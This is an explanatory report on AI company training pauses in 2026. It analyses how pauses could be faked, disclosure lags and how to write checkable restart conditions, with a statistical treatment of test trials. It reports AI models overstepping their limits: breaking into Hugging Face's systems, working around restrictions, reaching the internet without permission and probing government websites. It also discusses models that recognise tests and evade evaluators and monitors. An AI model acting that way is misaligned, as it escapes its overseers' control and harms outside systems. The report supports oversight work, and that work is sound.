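# How an AI Company Could Make a Development Pause Hard to Fake: Restart Conditions and Outside Oversight

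## What is an AI pause, and how could one be faked?

An AI pause is a declared, temporary stop to a specified part of AI development, such as training a model, testing it or letting the company's own staff use it. The company usually says it is pausing for safety, either because researchers have found that a model can do something dangerous or because the model has already done something nobody asked for. Pauses became a practical matter in August 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that they had stopped some of their training after models got into outside computer systems without permission.

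A pause by a single company is smaller in scope than a slowdown of the whole field. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the two. It describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed. Pacing across the field, according to the paper, needs governments and companies to coordinate and should be "legible and verifiable". The paper doesn't set that standard for pacing within a company, which is the kind both developers had done that summer. Outsiders who hear of such a pause must rely mostly on the company's own account.

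### How a frontier model is made, and where the work can stop

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, in stages. The model is a neural network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, such a network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. In pretraining, the network learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call a set of tasks with its scoring rule an environment. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves. In internal use, the company's employees use the model in their work, and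 release makes it available to customers.

These stages overlap. Staff test a model while it is still being trained, and they often use it before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses three broader stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment.

A company can halt one stage of development and continue the others. The oldest kind of pause is at release. The newsletter writer mtslive recalls in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and described it as too powerful to release widely. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it stopped internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after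 employees saw failures that its tests had missed. Anthropic's summer pauses affected both evaluation and RL. Neither company reported stopping pretraining.

How much a pause slows progress depends on which stage of development stops. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computing power when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. Halting reinforcement learning would therefore cut into a main source of progress, and a company that stopped only pretraining would give up less than the public might think.

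The ambiguity also makes it unclear which OpenAI pause came first. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. That is true only if internal use doesn't count as development, because OpenAI had reported a halt to internal use a month earlier.

### The vocabulary

Five terms recur in arguments about whether a pause is real.

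- The scope of a pause is the list of activities, models and computers that it covers, and by implication what continues. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, while smaller training runs, other research and product work went on.
- A trigger is the finding or event that a company has said will make it stop. OpenAI's safety framework (a developer's published document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do on finding them) sets a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and Forlini reported that the document committed the company to pausing development at that level.
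- A restart condition states what must be true, and who must find it true, before the paused work resumes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, supplies the "what" of one: structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.
- A commitment device is an arrangement made now that makes it costly or impossible to break a promise later. A contract that forbids a company to resume training until an outside body agrees would be one.
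- A costly signal is an act that informs observers because an insincere party would find it too expensive to copy. Leaving a large cluster of chips idle for months might qualify, provided the company had a profitable use for them.

The last two are easy to confuse, but one can exist without the other. A secret contract binds the company without informing the public. The public may learn something from idle chips, but the company is still free to switch them on tomorrow.

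### Five ways a pause can mislead

A pause may cover less than its name suggests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) carried a description stating that OpenAI "has paused frontier training efforts". The company's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a much more limited pause, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) called it "narrower than the word implies". A stage-by-stage list of which training runs and tests stopped and which continued exposes this kind of gap. In this case, a careful reader could identify much of what continued without such a list, because OpenAI had published the main exceptions.

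A company can also stop the project it named and continue the same work under another one. OpenAI's two-week halt applied to RL on its "latest models intended for deployment", which, read literally, excludes models meant to stay in-house. This gap in the wording is not evidence that OpenAI used it. To check whether work had moved, an investigator would need totals for the whole company. If the named run stopped but the computing power devoted to RL did not fall, the work probably continued elsewhere. The totals would need a breakdown by purpose, because an honest pause also moves people and chips to other work. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

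The company may then restart the work without anyone outside knowing. OpenAI announced its two-week slowdown on 18 August, after it had ended, and TechSpot noted that the company never gave a date for the start or for the return to normal pace. On 31 August, Anthropic described a freeze on changes to its RL environments that had begun in April and lasted about a month. The disclosure lag is the time between a stop or restart and the day the public learns of it. When the lag is long, nobody outside can check whether work has stopped while the pause is under way. Dated records could settle the question afterwards, including logs of which jobs ran on which chips and the copies of a model that engineers save at intervals during training. If a copy of the paused model saved mid-pause contained new training, that would be evidence that the work had continued.

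The standard for restarting is another weak point. A company that wants to restart normally writes, runs and marks the test itself, so it can make the test easier until the model passes. OpenAI wrote that its largest run would wait while staff "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say how much more. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended.) In the same post, it announced that it would revise its safety framework, perhaps to make it stricter, but a reader in August had no way to know. Standards can also weaken in practice without being rewritten. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which let those environments stay in use too long. An outsider needs the text of the standard as it stood on the day the work stopped, and every test result since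 then, including failures.

A pause in work that had already stalled is the hardest kind to expose, because every public statement about it can be true. The company did stop the training run, but it would have stopped anyway because it lacked chips or money, or because its engineers could not get the run to work. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was weighing a slower pace of development when it had also closed new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing capacity. Such a shortage gives a company a second reason to halt training, since the freed chips could serve customers, but it doesn't show that this was the real reason. Records from before the trigger, such as a schedule with a start date for the run, a chip reservation or an approved budget, would be better evidence of whether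 the company would otherwise have gone ahead.

Only some of this would be lying. Deception requires that people at the company knew outsiders would form a false belief and wanted them to. The broad phrase about "frontier training efforts" was a news outlet's summary, and the outlet may have been short of space. OpenAI's own word was "pacing", which eWeek, following The Verge, called deliberately fuzzy. The word is so vague that it can hardly be false. Asking a company precisely which runs it means helps to separate careless wording from deception. A company that wrote carelessly can list the runs, while one that meant to deceive has to refuse or invent a list, which logs and employees could show to be false.

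### The suspicion, and the honest company's problem

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in August 2026 that it is "always hard to tell from the outside if a lab is sincere" about pausing, or about safety more broadly. eWeek credits the remark to The Verge, which covered the pause in *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* Hobbhahn concluded that independent validation matters. Apollo does such work, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty he described exists regardless. By November, Apollo was one of the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot for embedded evaluators. These are members of outside organisations who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

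Others suspected particular motives. Some commenters on an online forum read OpenAI's pause as cover for money trouble. They suggested that the company had disappointed investors and would rather blame caution, which investors would expect to pass, than incompetence. One participant added that they were only describing how such a theory would work. Other commenters objected that the pause could not explain poor results that came before it, and that training a future model brings in no revenue today. TechSpot wondered whether political pressure was involved, after Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding action. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing stock-market listings and appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety.

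The pause could have been real whichever of these motives was behind it. If training stopped and resumed only after the model met a fixed standard, the public got what the company had promised, whatever its executives hoped to gain. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that safety is not a component separate from the technology. If that is right, commercial and safety reasons for stopping will often coincide. Motive matters mainly for predicting what the company will do later, because a company that paused when it was convenient has given no indication of what it will do when pausing is expensive.

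There is a decent case that OpenAI's pause was sincere. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She sees pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, which need not mean a delay of fixed length. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, said the pause broadly fitted the framework OpenAI had already published, so the company was not obviously improvising. Hobbhahn, though cautious about sincerity, also said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", which is a reason to think companies don't do it lightly.

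Even an honest company would struggle to prove that it had paused. Lists of runs, computing logs and test results would show outsiders that work had stopped, but they would also reveal to rivals how the company trains its models and to attackers where its defences are weak. The company produces these records itself, so a sceptic can ask what it left out, and it is harder to show that no training happened anywhere than to show that some did.

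A restart condition may also be vague for an innocent reason. Andrew Freedman told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend partly on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally", a difficulty that the people running the tests face before any outsider does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a good result may overstate how safe a model is. A company might decline to name a passing score because it doesn't yet know which score would show that a model is safe.

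An honest company and a dishonest one could therefore have published much the same blog post in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

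## What happened when AI companies stopped and restarted training in 2026?

OpenAI disclosed three stops between July and September 2026. Anthropic disclosed its own at the end of August and reported a further delay in November. None of these covered everything the company was doing. The same questions apply to each: what stopped and what continued, what restart condition the company had stated beforehand, who decided, what evidence became public, and how long the public waited to hear. The wait should be measured separately for the stop and the restart, because a company can announce a stop within days but take weeks to disclose that it has restarted, as OpenAI did in the autumn.

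### OpenAI withdraws a long-running model from its staff

The stop that OpenAI disclosed in July affected the use of a model but not training. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, which was built for long-running tasks, after it worked around restrictions during limited internal use. In about May 2026, the company had announced that the same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

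OpenAI kept working on the model during the pause. It wrote new tests based on the failures and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It also trained the model further, because its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks. The model had to change before staff could have it back, so ending the pause required more development. Someone who heard that OpenAI had paused the model might have wrongly assumed that development had stopped.

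The public did not know about the pause, so it had no restart condition to read beforehand. OpenAI described its test only afterwards. Engineers replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and rated all the ones they missed as low in severity, but it gave no counts. In a footnote, it acknowledged that a replay can differ from the original session, partly because of randomness and partly because engineers cannot recreate the setting perfectly, so a replay without misbehavior may mean only that the model happened to do something else. I think the choice of sessions is a bigger weakness than these differences.

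 The replays covered failures that OpenAI already knew about, whereas the original trouble came from failures that its tests had not anticipated.

OpenAI published three of the missed actions. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing sessions, and failed. An outsider could reasonably dispute the "low-severity" label, but only because OpenAI published the example. The company wrote "we concluded" and did not name any person or committee that approved the restart. OpenAI restored limited access, with a monitor that can halt a session and ask the user to review it. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

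When OpenAI disclosed all this on 20 July, it had already been restoring access for "several weeks". It did not say when it had withdrawn access. The delay allowed OpenAI to report that it had seen no serious circumvention since the restart, but the company could have announced the withdrawal immediately and reported this later.

### The August halt, and the large run that waited longer

In July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI responded with overlapping stops, and much of the confusion about the August pause comes from treating them as a single stop.

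Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the runs could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. It also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it decided that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that the company would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development.

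Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI was holding back part of its internal work, but did not report that it had halted RL. OpenAI never gave dates for the two-week halt, but an Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), places the company's first halt in July. If that was the RL halt, it began at least 18 days before OpenAI announced it on 18 August and ended at least four days before the announcement.

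The restart conditions varied in quality. No condition for the two-week halt was public before it ended. A "significant number" of Astra workloads were to stay paused until engineers had moved them into environments that met the new security standard, starting with safety and alignment work. An inspector could check that condition by seeing whether each job runs in the new environment. The largest planned RL run depended on more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests, which is a much looser condition.

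OpenAI restarted that run, its largest known one, on 28 August, ten days after telling the public that the run was on hold. It disclosed the restart four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI was still partly paused on 1 September, because it was holding back some smaller experimental runs, for which it gave no restart date.

The reason OpenAI gave for restarting does not quite match the condition it had set. In August it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended. In September it wrote that it had held back larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, while it set higher standards for the safety and security of their training environment. It said the run restarted once the new requirements were in place. A secure environment limits the damage a badly behaved model can do, but it is not evidence that the model behaves well. OpenAI may have met both standards. It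 published evidence about alignment in the same post but did not say which results, if any, it had relied on in deciding to restart the run.

The most relevant result came from a test that OpenAI modelled on the July incident. It gave models very hard tasks and planted bait in the surrounding systems to see whether they would attack those systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the bait in 56 percent of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to bypass an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions. These results are encouraging, but they are for Astra, and the run was for its successors. Further RL can change how a model behaves, which is why OpenAI had said it now required evidence throughout training. Other figures in the post, such as Astra's refusal of 91.5 percent of harmful hacking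 requests in tests designed to defeat its safeguards, concern misuse by customers and are mainly relevant to release.

OpenAI also confirmed in the post that Astra had reached the Critical level, which its framework tied to a pause. Axios had described the requirement as a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, and OpenAI judged that they now were. On that reading, the restart followed OpenAI's own rule, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had met that rule.

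OpenAI was more specific about who can stop a run than about who can restart one. Under the monitoring procedure it published on 18 August, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the August post, OpenAI gave no equivalent rule for restarts and did not identify who approved the end of the two-week halt.

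Product work continued throughout. OpenAI delayed Astra's release while it strengthened safeguards, but Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that the company had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra days earlier. The launch therefore came less than two weeks after the large run restarted. OpenAI said in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. It later published a fuller account of the July incident with a technical report. These documents help explain why the company stopped training, but they do not help anyone confirm that it did.

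### September's halt and its late-announced restart

OpenAI's next stop was broader and shorter. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to dates it gave in November, after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI seems to have stopped using these models internally too. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which carries a Reuters report, lists RL training and internal inference (running a model rather than training it) among the activities that resumed on 1 October.

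The public learned of the halt about five days after it began. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company announced the pause just hours later. The delay allowed much of the press to attribute the pause to the website incidents, which were probably not the reason for it. The work had stopped before the disclosure, and OpenAI later gave the research model's internet access as the reason. The incidents could still have influenced the decision, since the company may have known about them before 20 September.

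It is also unclear exactly when the research model got out. The Reuters text on KSL dates the incident to 2 September, while a later version, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month. If 2 September is right, OpenAI kept training for 18 days before it stopped, either because it had not noticed the incident or because it had not yet judged it serious enough. The date may instead be a mistake for 20 September, when the halt began, in which case the company stopped the same day. The dates OpenAI gave in November establish when the halt began but not when the model got out, so they don't show how quickly the company reacted.

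OpenAI stated its restart condition during the halt, which it had not done for the two-week halt in August. Condon reported that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition could be called circular because the test is the company's own confidence. OpenAI's plans that month also included repairing a network control and further testing, which are easier to check. The decision appears to have been OpenAI's alone. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

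When OpenAI restarted training, it reported that it had cut frontier training off from the internet altogether. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, OpenAI had earlier left a few connections open for tasks such as logging and checking identities. It then set its own agents to attack the training environment, and they found flaws in nearly all of these services. OpenAI installed patches, tightened network restrictions and reported the flaws to the suppliers of the affected software. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists offline environments among the new defences.

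This fits the September condition reasonably well, with additional safeguards, stricter network controls and a good deal of testing. The order of events is less clear. Finding and closing a vulnerability before training resumes helps to satisfy a restart condition, but if it is found three weeks later, that suggests the condition was too easy. Neither the Reuters report nor the Chinese one gives dates for the internal attacks, and on 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI also intends to keep the internet blocked during frontier training until it considers its safeguards sufficient, which is another open-ended condition that OpenAI itself judges.

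On 28 September, three days before it restarted training on 1 October, OpenAI published a proposal for structured safety documentation that could serve as a higher standard. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered its guidelines as an early version. Neither report of the restart mentions such a document for the resumed training. OpenAI may have written one for internal use, but the public can't tell whether it followed its own proposal that week.

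The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Someone who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for 28 days that its most advanced training was on hold, and would have been wrong for the last 22. The company had a fair reason to delay some details, because describing a software flaw before the supplier has fixed it helps attackers. But it could have said in one sentence that training had resumed, without revealing anything about any flaw.

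### The release that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, while training was still halted, OpenAI said it was also delaying a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The halt and the delay concern different stages of development, though news reports treated them as one slowdown.

OpenAI delayed the model because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Jain described the company's safety bar as extremely high, but not in enough detail for an outsider to work out how far short the model had fallen.

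Still, a delayed release is much easier to verify than a training pause. Customers can see whether a model is on sale, and a secret release would defeat its own purpose. The timing also made this delay a bigger commercial sacrifice than most, since OpenAI's annual developer conference opened in San Francisco the next day and a new model would have been an obvious thing to show there. The delay is modest evidence that OpenAI will give up something commercially valuable for safety, but it doesn't show whether the training clusters were idle that week.

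### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's earliest known stop of 2026 was the April freeze on changes to its RL environments. The company disclosed it four to five months after it began, the longest datable delay in the record. The freeze was also narrow, because a company can keep training in its existing environments without changing them.

The summer pause went further. Nolan reported on 2 September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic gave its account in the same 31 August post. Nolan doesn't identify the models or say when the pause began or ended, but if it followed the late-July reports and was over by the time of the post, it lasted at most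 about five weeks.

That window makes Anthropic's August statements awkward. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report and said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its measures held. If "several weeks" means three or more, Anthropic's own pause was either under way then or had only recently ended.

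There are innocent explanations. The statements may have concerned a different set of models, or a broader kind of pause than Anthropic's. The claim about its most capable models was also conditional, and the company may have decided that its measures had not held well enough elsewhere. Still, readers in mid-August would have concluded that Anthropic had no need to pause, and within two weeks they learned that it had done so. Most discussions of fake pauses concern a company that claims to have stopped when it hasn't, but Anthropic had stopped, or was about to finish stopping, while its public position suggested otherwise.

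Anthropic did not publish a restart condition for the summer pause, but it described two controls it had added. One system monitors a model as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan does not report that training had to wait for either control. The company said METR would review the incidents and promised more detail in the following weeks, so at the time of disclosure the evidence was mainly Anthropic's own description.

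On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed a further delay to training. A delay is harder to verify than a halt partway through a run because it leaves no gap in the logs. The only trace is a slipped schedule, which can have many causes unrelated to safety.

### The stops compared

The table covers the three OpenAI stops and Anthropic's summer pause. It leaves out the April freeze, the November delay and the held-back release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

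| | OpenAI, long-running model | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Internal access to one model | RL on the latest models for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| What continued | Further training of the same model | Smaller runs, other research, product work | Existing products and the developer conference | No reported halt to pretraining or products |
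| Restart condition stated beforehand | None in public | None for the two weeks; "more evidence of alignment" for the largest run | Confidence in additional safeguards | None in public |
| Who decided | OpenAI, with no named person or body | OpenAI, with no named person or body | OpenAI, with no named person or body | Anthropic, with no named person or body |
| Evidence published | Replay tests without counts | Test results for Astra; a technical report on the incident | Findings from attacks on its own systems; a list of repairs | A description of new controls; a promised METR review |
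| Lag after the stop | Longer than "several weeks" | At least 18 days, if the July date is right | About 5 days | Five weeks at most |
| Lag after the restart | "Several weeks" | At least 4 days for the two-week halt, on the same assumption; 4 days for the largest run | 22 days | No restart date given |

OpenAI became quicker to announce that it had stopped training, but not consistently quicker to announce that it had restarted. Announcing a restart took four days in August and 22 days in October. A cynical explanation is that companies are praised for stopping but not for restarting. Another is that OpenAI wanted to publish a full account of its repairs along with the news of the restart, and the account took time to write. Either explanation would produce the same delay, so we cannot tell from the delay which is right. The delay does show that a public commitment to pause did not guarantee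 prompt news of the pause's end.

OpenAI admitted that nearly all the remaining connections to its training environment had flaws, and it published examples of misbehaviour that its new monitor had missed. A company pausing only for show would have little reason to disclose either, so these admissions make it more likely that real safety work took place during the stops. They are weaker evidence that training stopped during that work, because engineers can attack and repair one set of computers while another continues to train.

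No report of these stops contains evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained secretly while claiming to have paused. The lack of evidence is a weaker sign that they really paused than it would be in an industry with routine inspections, because outsiders in September had almost no way to detect secret training. Employees could have detected it, and a secret run large enough to matter would have required many of them to keep quiet. The companies could not easily have relied on that, because more than 1,100 staff at the leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow the field.

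## What must a restart condition say before outsiders can check it?

After OpenAI restored staff access to the long-running model it had withdrawn, critics pointed to a gap in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had committed to stop developing any model with a Critical level of dangerous capability "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", but it had not published a Critical standard. The critics called this circular, because work may resume once the safeguards are good enough for work to resume. Even if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed a restart exactly as the rules require, outsiders would not learn how strong the safeguards had to be.

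The clause comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company applied to Astra. Another weakness is that the clause, read literally, only requires OpenAI to have specified suitable safeguards, which it could do on paper before building or testing any. OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied on that reading, since it reported that new protections were in place before it restarted its largest run in August. Still, outsiders can't check whether a condition has been met if the answer depends on which of two readings the company prefers.

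The trigger is much better defined. For hacking, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Testers can try to demonstrate that ability and compare results if they disagree, but they have nothing comparable to demonstrate for "a Critical standard".

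OpenAI's 1 September post on Astra described the safeguards the company thought Critical capabilities required, but it came out four days after the large run restarted. The same post announced the Critical finding, so outsiders could not compare the safeguards with a standard written before OpenAI knew what it had built. OpenAI has a reasonable defence for not writing one earlier, because Astra was the first model it placed at the Critical level, and in April 2025 it would have been writing safeguards for a model nobody had built. The clause is also useful as it stands, because it makes stopping the default and requires the company to write a standard before it continues.

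The new version of the company's framework is an obvious place for the missing standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that this version was on its way.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has the same imbalance. It explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. For hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, it describes three tiers of capability with examples of each. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, and it has treated a model as being in the higher tier when it could not rule that out. For safeguards, however, the framework requires only that the remaining risk fall to "acceptable levels", after which the model may be approved for further development.

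In the framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that justification no longer hold. If it published this record before a restart, readers would have much of what the Critical clause lacks. When OpenAI released the document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the gap in that older text still matters.

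Other developers have similar clauses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that each set conditions for halting work if the developer's safeguards were insufficient. These conditions cover when to stop, but they don't define what would count as sufficient.

### The parts of a checkable condition

A restart condition is checkable if two outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether the company has met it. The condition must include eight pieces of information to meet this standard. OpenAI's August condition for its largest run was that staff would "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It identified the run and, roughly, the kind of evidence that mattered, but included none of the other information.

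The right-hand column below rewrites that condition. It is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has proposed it.

| Part | Question it settles | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which work stays stopped, and where must the safeguards be running when it resumes? | All RL on successors to Astra, on any of the company's computers. The safeguards used in the test stay on in every later run and evaluation |
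| Measured quantity | What does the tester count? | Tasks in which the model tries to reach a computer system outside its assigned environment |
| Pass mark | What result is good enough? | A rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence |
| Test method | How does the tester produce the result? | 3,700 separately designed tasks, drawn at random from a sealed pool, with no failures |
| Tester | Who runs and scores the test? | An outside organisation that the company names before testing starts |
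| Attempts | How many tries does the company get? | Two. The second uses fresh tasks and follows a documented change to the model |
| Evidence | What does the public see? | The number of tasks and failures in each attempt, within five days, including a failed attempt |
| Amendment | Who may change these terms, and when? | The company, with published reasons, and never after an attempt has begun |

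A condition this detailed is longer than a sentence in a blog post but would still fit on one page. Publishing a pass mark and a count of failures reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models, so it avoids some of the secrecy problem that an honest company faces when it tries to prove it has paused.

A restart condition has to state where the safeguards apply as well as which work is halted. On 20 July, OpenAI described the safeguards that had justified returning the long-running model to staff. The next day it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation it had run with deployment safeguards switched off to measure hacking ability. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first could easily have assumed that safeguards strong enough to end a pause were running wherever the company used its riskiest models.

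Choosing what to count is hard because nobody can directly measure the harm that a restart condition is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's two frameworks also define that harm differently. The Preparedness Framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A risk could therefore be serious under the second framework but fall below the threshold of the first. The tester needs to count observable events that come before the harm, such as attempts to leave the test environment, and the company has to explain why fewer of them should mean less harm.

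A company can publish evidence without publishing everything. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* points out that the public may not be able to see the precise standard a company used to judge a safeguard adequate, or how uncertain that judgment was. It adds that demanding total disclosure would not solve this. In the illustration, the tester keeps the tasks secret while the company publishes the standard and the score. Readers don't have to trust the company about the result, though they do have to trust the tester about what the tasks contain.

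### How many clean trials are enough?

The figure of 3,700 tasks comes from two short calculations.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible after *n* clean tasks is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

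After 100 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. The 95 percent means that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through those 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. If the model fails once, the test can continue, but showing the same bound then takes about 4,750 trials in total.

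A score of zero failures therefore means little without the number of trials. OpenAI reported that Astra never misbehaved when given the chance in a test modelled on the July incident. A model with no failures in 50 trials could still have a true failure rate close to 6 percent, while no failures in 3,000 trials would be strong evidence that the rate is low.

The trials also have to differ from each other. If a tester makes 3,000 tasks by changing the names and file paths in 300 originals, the results may be worth little more than 300 trials, which support a bound of only 1 percent. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too lenient. At that rate, agents that carry out a million tasks a week would try to get out 1,000 times a week. The pass mark ought to depend on how much the model will be used and how likely the other safeguards are to stop it when it misbehaves.

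The number of attempts matters because an unsafe system sometimes passes by luck. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of passing each time. The chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so it has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once. If the company reports only the pass, the public may assume that an unsafe system had a 10 percent chance of producing that result, when it had a 65 percent chance.

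A company can allow itself more attempts if it makes each one harder. If it allows one attempt and requires 3,000 trials without a failure, a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing. To keep the total chance at about 5 percent with two attempts, the company must cut the chance to about 2.5 percent per attempt, which takes roughly 3,700 trials each. Ten attempts would take about 5,300 trials each.

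The limit on attempts applies only to the sealed tasks that decide whether the pause ends. Engineers have to test a model repeatedly to repair it, and they can still do that on their own practice tasks, where finding a problem doesn't use up an attempt.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Both calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish between the two, and this severely affects the results of both calculations.

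Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in the rest as often as it would in ordinary work. The tester then measures only a tenth of the true failure rate. Three thousand clean trials, which would otherwise indicate a rate below 1 in 1,000, show only that it is below 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, clean trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use, however many there are. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't help either, because an unsafe model that knows it is being tested has far more than a 10 percent chance of passing and will probably pass the first time.

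In OpenAI's capability tiers, a model in the middle tier for loss of control can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, but they imply that test results become less informative as models reach the levels at which a company most needs those results.

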